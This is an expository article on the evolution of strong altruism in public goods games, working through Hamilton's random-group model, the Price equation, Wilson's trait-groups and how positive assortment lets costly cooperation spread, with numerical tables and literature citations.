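# The evolution of strong altruism in public goods games and the role of positive assortment

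## The public goods game in which contributors get nothing back

In a public goods game, each member of a group can bear a cost to produce a benefit that group members share. Economists run it in the laboratory with tokens and a common pot. Evolutionary biologists use it to model costly acts that help an organism's neighbours, such as giving an alarm call or secreting an enzyme, and they count the payoffs in offspring instead of money. Players who bear the cost are called cooperators, and those who receive the benefit without bearing the cost are called defectors.

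In the familiar versions of the public goods game, a cooperator gets back a share of the benefit it produces. Cooperation is hardest for evolutionary theory to explain when the whole benefit goes to the other members of the group. Contributing is then strong altruism. Selection eliminates it when groups form at random for a single round. Biologists usually explain its persistence by positive assortment, which means that cooperators receive more help from others than defectors do.

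### A cell that bursts

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, built a clear example of this game using the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Cells of one strain make an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic, but they keep the enzyme inside. When the antibiotic arrives, a lethal gene switches on and the cell bursts, releasing the enzyme, which lowers the antibiotic concentration for surviving cells nearby. A second strain has neither the lethal gene nor the enzyme. The antibiotic kills some of these cells too, but their deaths release nothing that helps other cells.

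A burst cell cannot use the enzyme it has released, and it cannot reproduce. The trait passes to another generation because a few carriers survive. In cultures made up only of the bursting strain, a small minority of cells survived the treatment and grew back to a high density once the enzyme had lowered the antibiotic concentration. The survivors carry the same genes as the dead, so the reproductive loss caused by the trait is an average over all its carriers, including the few that lose nothing. In mixed cultures, the non-bursting cells recovered first and took over.

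Bacteria that have not been engineered to burst also do so. In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) exposed *E. coli* to a DNA-damaging toxin from another strain and saw about 85 per cent of the cells burst and release toxins of their own. In *Bacteria encode post-mortem protein catabolism that enables altruistic nutrient recycling*, Gibson, Frost and colleagues (2025) found that Lon protease, an enzyme that leaks out of dead *E. coli*, cuts the dead cells' proteins into pieces small enough for living cells to take up as food. The remains of cells without the enzyme gave living bacteria no growth benefit. The team killed the cells with ultrasound, so the experiment tested how dead cells benefit their neighbours, not whether cells kill themselves. Lon also helps living cells under stress, but under the conditions the team examined, that private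 benefit did not outweigh the cost of making the enzyme. The "cost" in these models is a net cost, after subtracting any private benefit of the trait.

### Fitness, inheritance and selection

In the simplest models, fitness is the number of offspring an individual can expect to leave. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 1, so a population of defectors, who neither contribute nor receive anything, exactly replaces itself. Contributing lowers the contributor's fitness by c and raises the combined fitness of those who benefit by b, where b is greater than c. Modellers keep c at or below 1 because nobody can leave fewer than zero offspring.

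Inheritance is equally bare. Each offspring has one parent and copies its strategy, cooperate or defect. Nobody learns or changes course during life.

Selection is then the change in p, the share of cooperators in the population, from one generation to the next. Let W_C be the average fitness of all cooperators, taken across every group they find themselves in, and W_D the same average for defectors. The share in the next generation is

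p′ = p·W_C / (p·W_C + (1 − p)·W_D).

Cooperators become more common if W_C exceeds W_D and rarer if it is lower. Both are averages over the whole population, so a type can do worse than its groupmates in every mixed group and still have the higher average if enough of its members are in productive groups.

### The payoffs

Take a group of n individuals, i of whom cooperate. In the others-only game, each contribution is split equally among the n − 1 other members, so a cooperator collects from the i − 1 other cooperators while a defector collects from all i of them:

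- cooperator: 1 − c + (i − 1)b/(n − 1)
- defector: 1 + ib/(n − 1)

*Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) takes these payoffs, apart from notation, from the original model of the 1970s. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in others-only public goods* (2025) uses the same payoffs without the baseline of 1, written from the position of a single player. If k of that player's n − 1 partners cooperate, the player receives kb/(n − 1) − c by contributing and kb/(n − 1) by not contributing. Not contributing therefore yields c more, whatever the value of k. Game theorists say that defection dominates, because it gives a higher payoff against every possible set of partners.

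In the whole-group game, all n members, including the contributor, share each contribution. A cooperator then has fitness 1 − c + ib/n and a defector has fitness 1 + ib/n. In a group of four with c = 0.10 and b = 0.24, one contribution gives 0.08 to each of the three other members when the contributor is excluded, and 0.06 to each of the four members in the whole-group game.

| Cooperators in the group (i) | Others-only: cooperator | Others-only: defector | Whole-group: cooperator | Whole-group: defector |
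|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.14 | – | 1.14 | – |

Within any mixed group, defectors beat cooperators by 0.18 in the first game and 0.10 in the second. The gap is wider in the others-only game because a defector there collects from one more contributor than a cooperator does. The two games distribute the benefit differently, but the group's summed fitness in each row is the same for both because every contribution adds b − c = 0.14. A group of four cooperators does equally well under either rule.

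### Strong and weak altruism

An individual's loss from contributing is the difference between a defector's value in one row of the table and a cooperator's value in the row below, because switching from defecting to cooperating adds a cooperator to the group. The gap between defectors and cooperators within a group therefore does not measure this loss. In the others-only game, a defector with one cooperating partner has 1.08 and would have 0.98 if it contributed, a loss of exactly c. In the whole-group game, the same switch would take it from 1.06 to 1.02, a loss of only 0.04, because 0.06 of its own contribution returns to it.

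Altruism is strong when the contributor's own share of the benefit is smaller than the cost, and weak when that share covers the cost but defectors in the same group still do better. In *The role of the ecological scaffold*, Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) call altruism strong if a non-altruist would lose fitness by becoming an altruist. Contributing to an others-only good is strong altruism whatever the values of b, c and n, because the producer's share is zero. The producer of a whole-group good gets back b/n, so contributing is strong altruism when b is less than nc and weak otherwise.

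Doubling the benefit in the example to b = 0.48 changes contributing to the whole-group good from strong to weak altruism, because a contributor now gives up 0.10 and gets back 0.12. If the group grows from four members to five, the returned share drops to 0.096 and contributing is strongly altruistic again. Whether a trait is strongly or weakly altruistic therefore depends on the setting as well as the trait. For example, many bacteria secrete siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron and make it available to nearby cells, including the producer. Whether a producer is a weak or strong altruist depends on how many cells share the iron and how much it benefits them.

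In economists' standard laboratory game, which is a whole-group game, the experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, so each token returns less than a token to its contributor. By the definition above, contributing in this game is also strong altruism, even though the contributor gets something back.

### Whether weak altruism is altruism

Biologists disagree about whether weak altruism should count as altruism. Suppose two groups of four play the whole-group game with b = 0.48, one with three cooperators and the other with one. In the first group, each cooperator has a payoff of 1.26 and the defector has 1.36. In the second, the cooperator has 1.02 and each defector has 1.12. Cooperators do worse than defectors in both groups, but their average payoff across the two groups is higher, at 1.20 compared with 1.18, so cooperation spreads.

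Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, describes two ways to classify such a case. Researchers who use kin selection, which adds up a trait's effects on its bearer and the bearer's relatives, call a behaviour altruistic only if it lowers the bearer's own lifetime reproduction. They would not call the contributor here an altruist, because it gains 0.02 by contributing. Researchers who use multilevel selection, which splits selection into parts within and between groups, call a trait altruistic if it is selected against within groups, so they would call the contributor an altruist. Smith points out that both approaches predict the same change in gene frequencies and differ only in how they describe it.

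The disagreement is therefore about terminology, but Requejo-Martínez (2013) complains in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* that researchers misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different things. A statement like "altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups" is correct for weak altruism and, in the standard models, wrong for strong altruism, so readers cannot judge it without knowing which kind the author means. Fontanari and Santos acknowledge the distinction between cooperation and altruism but then use the two words more or less interchangeably. With an others-only good, however, the contributor is an altruist on either definition, because it does worse than its groupmates and worse than it would have done by defecting.

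### Where the problem came from

*Biological Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Charles Darwin raised this puzzle in *The Descent of Man* (1871) when he discussed self-sacrifice among humans. Selection within a tribe should work against the brave, while competition between tribes should favour those with more brave members. Darwin did not settle which effect would be stronger. In a 1975 essay, the English biologist W. D. Hamilton called Darwin's open problem "really the starting-point of my own argument", in a passage reproduced in *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011), a blog post on the history of the idea.

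In Hamilton's model, individuals form temporary groups of size n. An altruist gives up k units of its own fitness and adds K units to the joint fitness of its n − 1 companions. This is the others-only game with k in place of c and K in place of b. Each group sends offspring into a common pool in proportion to its total fitness, the groups dissolve, and new groups form from the pool. Hamilton concluded that altruism could not spread in this model unless altruists had some tendency to end up in the same groups.

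The American biologist David Sloan Wilson published a similar model in the same year in *A Theory of Group Selection*, which he reprinted in his doctoral thesis, Wilson (1976). He started from the observation that animals often mate over a much larger area than the patches in which they feed, compete and get eaten. A caterpillar, for example, spends its life on one plant or a few, but as a butterfly it ranges over whole fields. Wilson called the population of each patch a trait-group. He described a trait by how much it changes its bearer's fitness and how much it changes each neighbour's. He found that if individuals settle in trait-groups at random, a trait spreads when it increases its bearer's fitness, even if the neighbours gain more.

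That condition separates weak from strong altruism. The bearer's own change is b/n − c for a whole-group good, which may be positive, and −c for an others-only good, which is always negative. The thesis already contains the phrase "weak altruism", which on Wilson's account evolves routinely in populations divided this way, and he later paired it with "strong". He also thought the controversy had focused on the wrong word, and cared more about whether populations come to maximise their collective fitness, by selfish or altruistic means.

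The biologist John Pepper drew the other distinction in 2000, between "whole-group" traits, where the actor is among the recipients, and "other-only" traits, where it is not. The two pairs of terms overlap but are not equivalent, and authors have sometimes confused them. Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, observe that other-only traits are plainly altruistic, while whole-group traits cause confusion because they may benefit both the actor and the recipients.

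Hamilton's and Wilson's models both shift the focus from the payoffs to the make-up of the groups. The others-only column of the table shows why. Suppose four cooperators and four defectors are split into two groups of four. If each group has two of each, cooperators average 0.98 and defectors 1.16. If one group has three cooperators and the other has one, the averages are 1.02 and 1.12, so the cooperators' share still falls. If all four cooperators are in one group and all four defectors in the other, cooperators average 1.14 and defectors 1.00, and the cooperators' share rises from 50 to about 53 per cent. The cost, the benefit and the population are the same in all three cases. How must cooperators and defectors be grouped for a cooperator that gets nothing back to leave, on average, more descendants than a defector?

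## Why strong altruism dies out in randomly formed groups

Hamilton showed in a 1975 essay that when individuals form groups at random, cooperators disappear from the population however large the benefit they create, even though groups with more cooperators produce more offspring.

### One generation of Hamilton's model

The cycle starts with a large pool of young individuals, a share p of whom are cooperators. They settle in groups of n without regard to type and play the others-only game once. Each group produces offspring in proportion to its members' combined fitness, and each member's share of those offspring is proportional to its own fitness. The offspring leave, mix in a common pool and settle in new groups.

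Competition therefore happens in two steps. Groups compete over how many offspring they send out, and members of each group compete over how many of those offspring are theirs. If a group's combined fitness is 4.4 and one member's fitness is 1.2, the group sends out 4.4 offspring on average, and that member is the parent of a fraction 1.2/4.4 of them, or 1.2 offspring. Each individual's average number of offspring thus equals its own payoff. Fontanari and Santos show that random variation in a group's output makes no difference when there are very many groups, because only the average enters the calculation.

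If groups of four form at random from a pool that is half cooperators, then out of every 16 groups, on average one has no cooperators, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, each cooperator gives 0.1 to each of its three companions.

| Cooperators in the group | Groups out of 16 | Offspring per group | Cooperators among them | Cooperators' share, before and after |
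|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0% → 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 25% → 21.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 50% → 45.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 75% → 71.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 100% → 100% |
| All 16 groups | 16 | 70.4 in total | 33.6 in total | 50% → 47.7% |

The cooperators' share falls in every mixed group. The more cooperative groups contribute more individuals to the new pool, which offsets part of this loss, but only 47.7 per cent of the pool are cooperators.

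The general result takes a few lines. A cooperator has n − 1 companions, each of them a cooperator with probability p, and each cooperating companion gives it b/(n − 1). On average it receives bp. A defector's companions come from the same pool, so it also receives bp on average. Hence

W_C = 1 − c + bp and W_D = 1 + bp,

and the average fitness of the whole population is 1 + (b − c)p. The cooperators' share in the next generation is

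p′ = p(1 − c + bp) / (1 + (b − c)p).

Subtracting p from both sides gives the change:

p′ − p = −cp(1 − p) / (1 + (b − c)p).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present. Fontanari and Santos obtain the same recurrence and note that it matches Hamilton's derivation if you correct a slip in his expression for average fitness. The slip did not affect his conclusion.

The formula does not depend on group size, and b appears only in the denominator, so a larger benefit slows the decline without reversing it. Raising b from 0.3 to 3 in the example leaves cooperators at 49.0 per cent after one generation instead of 47.7. When cooperators are rare, they almost never receive help, so their share is multiplied by about 1 − c each generation, whatever b is. With the original values, cooperators fall from half the population to under 1 per cent in about 46 generations, and average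 fitness drops from 1.10 to almost 1.00. A population of only cooperators would have an average fitness of 1.20, but a few defectors entering it would each have a fitness of 1.30 and would spread.

The argument holds even if benefits are not proportional to the number of cooperators. The first cooperating companion might be worth a great deal and the second very little, or help might be useless until three companions provide it. In either case, cooperators and defectors have the same odds of having any given number of cooperating companions, so they receive the same average benefit and differ only in the fitness that cooperators lose by helping. The argument does depend on groups dissolving after one generation and on each offspring having a single parent. Models in which groups last for several generations, or in which both parents must come from the same group, have produced different results.

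### Selection within groups and between them

Hamilton reached his result using an equation devised by George Price, which let him measure the advantage of cooperative groups separately from the disadvantage of cooperators inside them. He had thought group selection so vague and weak that biologists could do without it. But he wrote in his memoir that a group-level extension of Price's formula gave him "a far better understanding of group selection", a passage quoted in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), a series of posts defending group selection.

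Write p_g for the share of cooperators in a group, w_g for the average fitness of its members, Δp_g for the change in the cooperators' share among that group's offspring, and w̄ for the average fitness of the whole population. The cooperators' share in the new pool is the average of p_g + Δp_g across groups, with each group weighted by its output. For groups of equal size, this means that w̄p′ is the average of w_g(p_g + Δp_g). Subtracting w̄p from both sides gives the Price equation:

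w̄Δp = Cov(w_g, p_g) + E(w_gΔp_g).

The first term is a covariance, which is positive when groups with more cooperators have higher average fitness. The second term is the average change within groups, weighted by each group's output.

For the first term, a group's average fitness is 1 + (b − c)p_g, so the covariance is b − c times the variance of p_g. Random draws of n individuals give a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The between-group part of the change is therefore

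(b − c)p(1 − p)/n.

For the second term, a cooperator has c + b/(n − 1) less fitness than a defector in the same group: it pays the cost, and it has one cooperating companion fewer. Multiplying this gap by p_g(1 − p_g) gives the loss in each group, and the average of p_g(1 − p_g) over random groups is p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n. The within-group part is

−(c + b/(n − 1))p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n.

The two parts add up to −cp(1 − p). Khan's *Innate social aptitudes of man* goes through Hamilton's essay step by step. In Hamilton's notation, the result is wΔq = −kpq, where k is the cost and q is the altruists' share.

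In the example, the between-group part is +0.0125 and the within-group part is −0.0375. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.1 gives a gain of 1.1 percentage points from differences between groups and a loss of 3.4 points within them. With b = 3, the between-group part would rise to +0.18125, more than fourteen times as much, but the within-group part would fall to −0.20625, so the sum would still be −0.025.

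The benefit raises the output of groups that contain cooperators, but it also widens the gap between defectors and cooperators inside mixed groups. When groups form at random, these effects are equal and opposite, each b/n. Boyd and Schonmann (2019), in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, trace the reason to Hamilton's 1964 work. Help given to random partners reaches carriers and non-carriers of the gene in proportion to their numbers, so the benefit does not change their relative fitness, but only carriers lose fitness by helping.

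Cooperators decline at the same rate at every group size. Smaller groups help them in one way, because chance makes small groups differ more from one another. Half of the total variance lies between groups when groups have two members, compared with a quarter when they have four and a hundredth when they have a hundred. But smaller groups also widen the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators in the same group. The gap is widest in a mixed pair, where the defector gets all of b and the cooperator gets none of it, a difference of c + b.

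The Price equation is an identity, which Frank calls a mathematical tautology, and it holds for any division of a population into groups, even an arbitrary one. It gives the change in the average over one generation, but not the variances needed to calculate the next change. In Hamilton's model those variances can be calculated, because new groups form at random every generation and the variance between them is always p(1 − p)/n.

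### When the contributor gets a share

The outcome changes if the contributor is among the recipients. In the whole-group game, a cooperator receives b/n from its own contribution and, on average, b(n − 1)p/n from its companions. A defector receives only the second amount. The difference in average fitness is therefore b/n − c, so cooperators spread from any starting share when b/n exceeds c.

The between-group part is still (b − c)p(1 − p)/n, because a group's total output is the same in both games. The within-group part shrinks in magnitude to −cp(1 − p)(n − 1)/n, because everyone in a group now receives the same benefit and a cooperator ends up behind a defector only by the cost c. The within-group part therefore no longer contains a term in b to cancel the one in the between-group part.

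With n = 4, c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the returned share is 0.075, which is less than the cost. Cooperators therefore still decline, but only from 50 to 49.4 per cent in one generation. With b = 0.48, the returned share is 0.12, and they rise to 50.4 per cent. In the others-only game, they would fall to 47.9 per cent with the same benefit.

Dividing a population into groups at random is enough to let weak altruism spread, because a contributor's share of their own contribution then always goes to a cooperator. In a population with no groups, everyone would share every contribution, so defectors would receive as much as cooperators while contributing nothing, and would always win. Fontanari and Santos attribute the fame of the early group-selection models to this result.

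Pepper (2000), in *Relatedness in Trait Group Models of Social Evolution*, describes the contrast between whole-group and others-only traits in terms of relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance the actor and a recipient are to carry the same gene. The actor is one of the n recipients of a whole-group trait, so relatedness is 1/n even in randomly formed groups. An others-only trait does not benefit the actor, so relatedness is positive only when there is positive assortment.

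### Finite populations

The calculation so far assumes a population so large that removing one individual does not change the proportion of cooperators among the rest. In a finite population, cooperators are slightly less likely to be grouped with other cooperators, because no individual can be its own partner.

Let R be the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's partners minus the same average for a defector's partners. With random grouping in a very large population, R is zero. Now suppose that there are N individuals, pN of them cooperators. A cooperator draws its partners from the N − 1 others, among whom pN − 1 are cooperators. A defector also draws from N − 1 others, but all pN cooperators are among them. Therefore

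R = (pN − 1)/(N − 1) − pN/(N − 1) = −1/(N − 1).

In a population of eight with four cooperators, three of a cooperator's seven possible partners cooperate, compared with four of a defector's seven, so R is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7. Any other mix of cooperators and defectors gives the same value. In a population of size N, R is −1/(N − 1), so a cooperator's average fitness is lower than a defector's by c + b/(N − 1), and a larger benefit widens the gap. The gap within a single group has the same form, with n in place of N, because a lone group is a population of size n.

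The correction is small unless the population is tiny. Santos and Szathmáry simulated 240 individuals in 60 random groups of four, for which R averages −1/239, or about −0.004. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, this adds less than 0.001 to the cooperators' disadvantage.

Chance matters more than this correction in such a population. The make-up of groups varies randomly, so R fluctuates from one generation to the next, and a lucky run could in principle carry a costly trait to fixation. In their baseline simulations, where no other gene affected the outcome, Santos and Szathmáry introduced the altruistic gene more than 250,000 times at a share of about 5 per cent. The population lost it every time, after 16 generations on average. At that share, the probability that a given group of four consists entirely of altruists is less than four in a million.

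### Wilson's suggestion about patchy environments

Wilson suggested in his 1975 article that groups in nature may vary more in composition than random grouping would produce. Ecologists had often found animals distributed more patchily than chance would predict, and he thought that varied surroundings could strengthen selection between groups. In his formula, whether a trait spreads depends partly on how much the composition of groups varies. If all groups have the same composition, a trait spreads only when it raises its bearer's fitness by more than it raises each neighbour's. If groups vary randomly, any gain for the bearer is enough. If they vary more than that, a trait can spread even though it lowers the bearer's fitness, and Wilson gave alarm calls as an example.

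In the example he worked through, female insects arrive on a patch at random, each lays e eggs, and the larvae then mingle. Each patch has the same proportions of the two types as among the mothers, but e times as many individuals. A trait that harms its bearer now spreads if the bearer's loss is less than e − 1 times the gain to each groupmate. With ten eggs per female and a gain of 0.02 to each groupmate, the trait spreads if the loss is below 0.18.

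The factor e − 1 is the number of siblings that each larva has in its patch. The extra variance comes from their common mother, not from the patchiness of the environment. Wilson held that this fell outside the traditional idea of kin selection because the larvae did not stay in separate families. A year later, in the conclusion to his thesis, he moved closer to treating it as kin selection, writing that at its strongest his model became "conceptually identical to kin selection".

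According to Fontanari and Santos, the geneticist Brian Charlesworth corrected the suggestion about the environment in a 1979 note. The averages already derived show why the suggestion fails. Suppose that a lush plant attracts twenty larvae and a poor one attracts two. If cooperators and defectors are equally drawn to the lush plant, both groups are still random samples from the same pool. On either plant, cooperators and defectors have the same mix of companions on average, so the difference in group size gives cooperators no advantage to offset c. Rich food that doubles everyone's offspring does not help cooperators either, because defectors are just as likely to find it.

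Variation in group size can still favour cooperators when altruism is weak. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) analyses a game in which one individual can complete a task alone, such as clearing a snowdrift from a road. Everyone in the group benefits equally once the task is done, and those who work split the cost. Individuals keep joining and leaving, so groups vary in size and some individuals are alone. If the benefit to one individual exceeds the cost of the whole task, this variation favours cooperators and can eliminate defectors, because lone cooperators gain from doing the work while lone defectors get nothing. If the cost exceeds that benefit, cooperators die out whatever the distribution of group sizes, unless they are strongly assorted.

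Fluctuating environments do not help rare altruists increase either. *Evolution of altruism under group selection in large and small populations* (1979) considers very large local populations that mix every generation. In these populations, group selection could affect how common an altruistic gene was in the long run, but not the conditions under which the gene first increased.

A varied environment can supply the missing variance if the two types respond to it differently. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, quotes a 1975 essay in which Hamilton imagined that a gene for altruism might also influence which habitat its bearers prefer. Altruists would then settle near each other without being related or recognising each other, and their help would go disproportionately to carriers of the same gene.

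## How much positive assortment is needed and how it is measured

A cooperator that gets nothing back from its own contribution starts out c behind a defector. It can catch up only if it receives more help from its partners than defectors receive from theirs. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) works out how much more by splitting each payoff into a part from the individual's own behaviour and a part from everyone else's.

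### The condition Rb > c

In the others-only game, let e_C be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's n − 1 partners, and e_D the same average for a defector. Each cooperating partner gives b/(n − 1).

| | Payoff from own behaviour | Average payoff from partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | −c | e_C·b/(n − 1) |
| Defector | 0 | e_D·b/(n − 1) |

The difference in average fitness is therefore

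W_C − W_D = (e_C − e_D)b/(n − 1) − c.

Dividing e_C and e_D by n − 1 turns them into shares of cooperators among partners, and the difference between the shares is R:

R = (e_C − e_D)/(n − 1).

Cooperators become more common if

Rb > c.

R must therefore exceed c/b. If the benefit is ten times the cost, an R just above 0.1 is enough. If the benefit barely exceeds the cost, R has to be close to 1, so cooperators and defectors must almost never share a group. In the earlier example of four cooperators and four defectors in two groups, with c = 0.10 and b = 0.24, R had to exceed about 0.42. R is −1/3 with two cooperators in each group, 0 with three in one and one in the other, and 1 with complete separation, so only complete separation favours cooperators.

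The change in the cooperators' share over one generation is

p′ − p = (Rb − c)p(1 − p) / (1 + (b − c)p),

which reduces to the formula for randomly formed groups when R is zero. With c = 0.1, b = 0.3 and half the population cooperating, R = 1/3 makes the help exactly pay for the cost, so nothing changes.

R is 0.5 if, for example, out of every eight groups of four, two contain only cooperators, two contain only defectors, two have three cooperators and two have one. A cooperator then has 2.25 cooperators among its three partners on average, and a defector has 0.75. Cooperators average 1.125 and defectors 1.075, so the cooperators' share rises from 0.5 to about 0.511. Defectors still do 0.2 better than cooperators in every mixed group. But the between-group part of the Price equation is larger than under random grouping (0.03125 instead of 0.0125) because groups differ more, and the within-group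 loss is smaller (0.01875 instead of 0.0375) because fewer cooperators share a group with defectors.

The expected share of cooperators is R + (1 − R)p among a cooperator's partners and (1 − R)p among a defector's. These shares would result if each partner were chosen to match the individual's own type with probability R and otherwise drawn at random from the population. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, credit this model to Alan Grafen (1979) and note that Hamilton had analysed the same pattern of interaction in 1971.

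### Hamilton's rule

The condition Rb > c is a form of Hamilton's rule, from 1964. Biologists now usually write the rule as rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the individual it helps. Hamilton had relatives in mind, but the derivation above uses only the difference between the help that cooperators receive and the help that defectors receive.

Fletcher and Doebeli describe two ways to count the benefits that donors provide to recipients. Direct fitness counts them for the recipient, as part of the number of offspring an individual has with all the help it received. Inclusive fitness credits the donor with the effects of its help on others, weighted by relatedness. Both methods lead to the same conclusion about whether a trait spreads, provided the same benefit isn't counted for both donor and recipient.

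Fletcher and Doebeli think that biologists have mistaken these accounting methods for rival causes. They object to the claim by West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) that indirect benefits explain altruistic cooperation while direct benefits explain only cooperation that leaves the cooperator better off. They argue that if altruism spreads, its carriers must on average have more offspring than non-carriers, so they must have received enough direct benefit from others to make up for what they gave. This is true, but it is consistent with the 2007 claim if "direct benefit" means the return on an individual's own act, which is zero for a contribution to an others-only good.

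### When the contributor counts as a recipient

Fletcher and Doebeli work mainly with the whole-group game, in which a cooperator also receives b/n from itself. Their condition for cooperation to spread is

((e_C + 1)/n − e_D/n)b > c.

The term in front of b is another measure of relatedness, because it counts the actor among its own recipients. Since e_C − e_D equals R(n − 1), it can be written as

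1/n + R(n − 1)/n.

In groups of four, the whole-group measure is 1/4 when R = 0, 1/2 when R = 1/3, and 1 when R = 1. It is also the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups.

Whole-group relatedness applies to games in which contributors share in the good they produce, while R, the relatedness to other group members, applies to others-only games. Suppose a biologist studies groups of four, finds a whole-group relatedness of 1/2, and applies it to an others-only good with c = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The product of relatedness and b is 0.15, which exceeds c, so the biologist would predict that cooperators spread. But R is only 1/3, so the correct product is 0.1, which equals c, and the cooperators' share doesn't change. The reverse mistake is to multiply R by b in a whole-group game, which leaves out the contributor's own share. It would wrongly predict that weak altruism dies out in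 randomly formed groups, where R is zero. Biologists can describe the spread of weak altruism in these groups as altruism evolving either without relatedness or at a relatedness of 1/n, and both descriptions predict the same births and deaths.

Anyone who prefers to use R throughout can subtract the returned share from the cost. The contributor's net cost is then c − b/n, the benefit to others is b(n − 1)/n, and the condition becomes

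R·b(n − 1)/n > c − b/n.

When the net cost is negative, altruism is weak and spreads without assortment, but it can still fail if assortment is negative. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine a population in which every group has exactly one cooperator. A cooperator then has no cooperating partners and each defector has one, so whole-group relatedness is zero and cooperators do worse than defectors however large the benefit. For example, with n = 4, c = 0.1 and b = 0.48, the cooperator gains 0.02 from its own act, but each of its three defecting partners gains 0.12. The distinction between weak and strong altruism therefore matches the distinction between success and failure only when groups form at random.

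### What has to be assorted

So far, every cooperator has carried the same gene, so counting cooperative partners has been the same as counting partners with that gene. Fletcher and Doebeli separate the two counts with a thought experiment. Suppose a bacterium can switch on production of a shared enzyme through either of two genes, A or B, at different places in the genome. Carrying both is lethal, so the population contains cooperators with A, cooperators with B, and defectors with neither. An experimenter pairs every A carrier with a B carrier and every defector with another defector.

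If A carriers and B carriers each make up a quarter of the population, and c is 0.1 and b is 0.3 as before, every cooperator has a fitness of 1.2 and every defector has a fitness of 1.0. Each cooperation gene rises from 25 to about 27.3 per cent in one generation, and the defectors eventually disappear. Yet no cooperator ever helps a carrier of its own cooperation gene. Relatedness measured on gene A alone is negative, because none of the A carriers has a partner with A, while a third of the non-carriers do.

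Fletcher and Doebeli conclude that cooperation genes must be assorted with helpful behaviour, whichever gene produces it. They extend the argument to cooperation between species. A cooperative plant, for instance, needs more help from its insect partners than an uncooperative plant gets from its own. The experiment works even with suicidal help. Suppose that each carrier bursts with probability q before reproducing, which gives its partner a benefit b. With a baseline fitness of 1, a carrier's expected fitness is (1 − q)(1 + qb), which exceeds 1 if (1 − q)b > 1.

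Defenders of Hamilton's rule can reply by measuring relatedness on the trait. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), van Veelen gives each individual a score that can stand for one gene or a set of genes affecting the same behaviour. If carriers of A and carriers of B both score 1 and defectors score 0, cooperators meet only cooperators, so R is 1 and the rule predicts the outcome correctly. *The inclusive fitness controversy* also notes that the most general form of the rule covers cases in which r is positive for reasons other than kinship.

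The reply preserves the rule, but only if relatedness no longer has to describe family ties or identical copies of one gene. Fletcher and Doebeli call their example "admittedly very artificial", and it does depend on an experimenter who can tell the genes apart. The example does not show how often anything other than shared descent brings cooperators together in nature.

### Benefits that do not add up

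The condition Rb > c rests on the assumption that a partner's help is worth the same whether or not the recipient also helps, which is often false. For example, two hunters may catch an animal that neither could catch alone, or two individuals may produce more of an enzyme than either can use.

For pairs, one extra term is enough. Let each partner of a cooperator receive b as before, and let both members of the pair receive a further d when both cooperate. A cooperator meets another with probability R + (1 − R)p and then gains b + d. A defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − R)p and gains b. Subtracting one average from the other gives the condition

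Rb + (R + (1 − R)p)d > c.

The condition now includes p, the share of cooperators, so the outcome depends on how common they already are. With c = 1, b = 2, d = 1 and R = 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.75 + 0.75p, which exceeds 1 only when p is above 1/3. Cooperators die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it. A few cooperators could invade a population of defectors only if R(b + d) exceeded c, which here requires R to be above 1/3. With these values of c and d, the extra benefit exactly offsets the cost when the partner also cooperates, so contributing is a sacrifice only when the partner defects. Cooperators would still decline at every value of p between 0 and 1 if pairs formed at random.

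A negative d, meaning that two contributions are worth less than twice one, has the opposite effect. With c = 1, b = 4, d = −1 and R = 0.4, cooperators spread when they make up less than a third of the population and decline when they make up more, so the population settles at one cooperator for every two defectors.

More assortment still helps cooperators in both examples. Cooney and colleagues studied pairs in a finite population where one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. They proved that, for any strength of selection, more assortment improves the cooperators' prospects at every mixture of cooperators and defectors if a player, whatever its own strategy, is never worse off with a cooperating partner and is sometimes better off. In the notation used here, neither b nor b + d may be negative, and at least one must be positive.

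### Larger groups need more than one number

In groups of two, R and p fully determine how often cooperators and defectors are paired with each type. In larger groups, they determine only the average number of cooperating partners, which is sufficient if benefits are proportional to that number. Otherwise, the distribution of the number around its average also matters.

In a large population where half of the groups of four have three cooperators and half have one, R is zero because cooperators and defectors both have 1.5 cooperating partners on average. If the benefit is proportional to the number of cooperating partners, cooperators' average fitness is c lower than defectors'. The result changes if a recipient gains 0.3 when at least two partners cooperate and nothing otherwise. Three-quarters of the cooperators have two cooperating partners and get the benefit, but only a quarter of the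 defectors, those grouped with three cooperators, get it. With c = 0.1, cooperators average 1.125 and defectors 1.075, so strong altruism spreads although R is zero. Cooperators still need to receive more benefit than defectors do, but R does not measure that difference when the benefit has a threshold.

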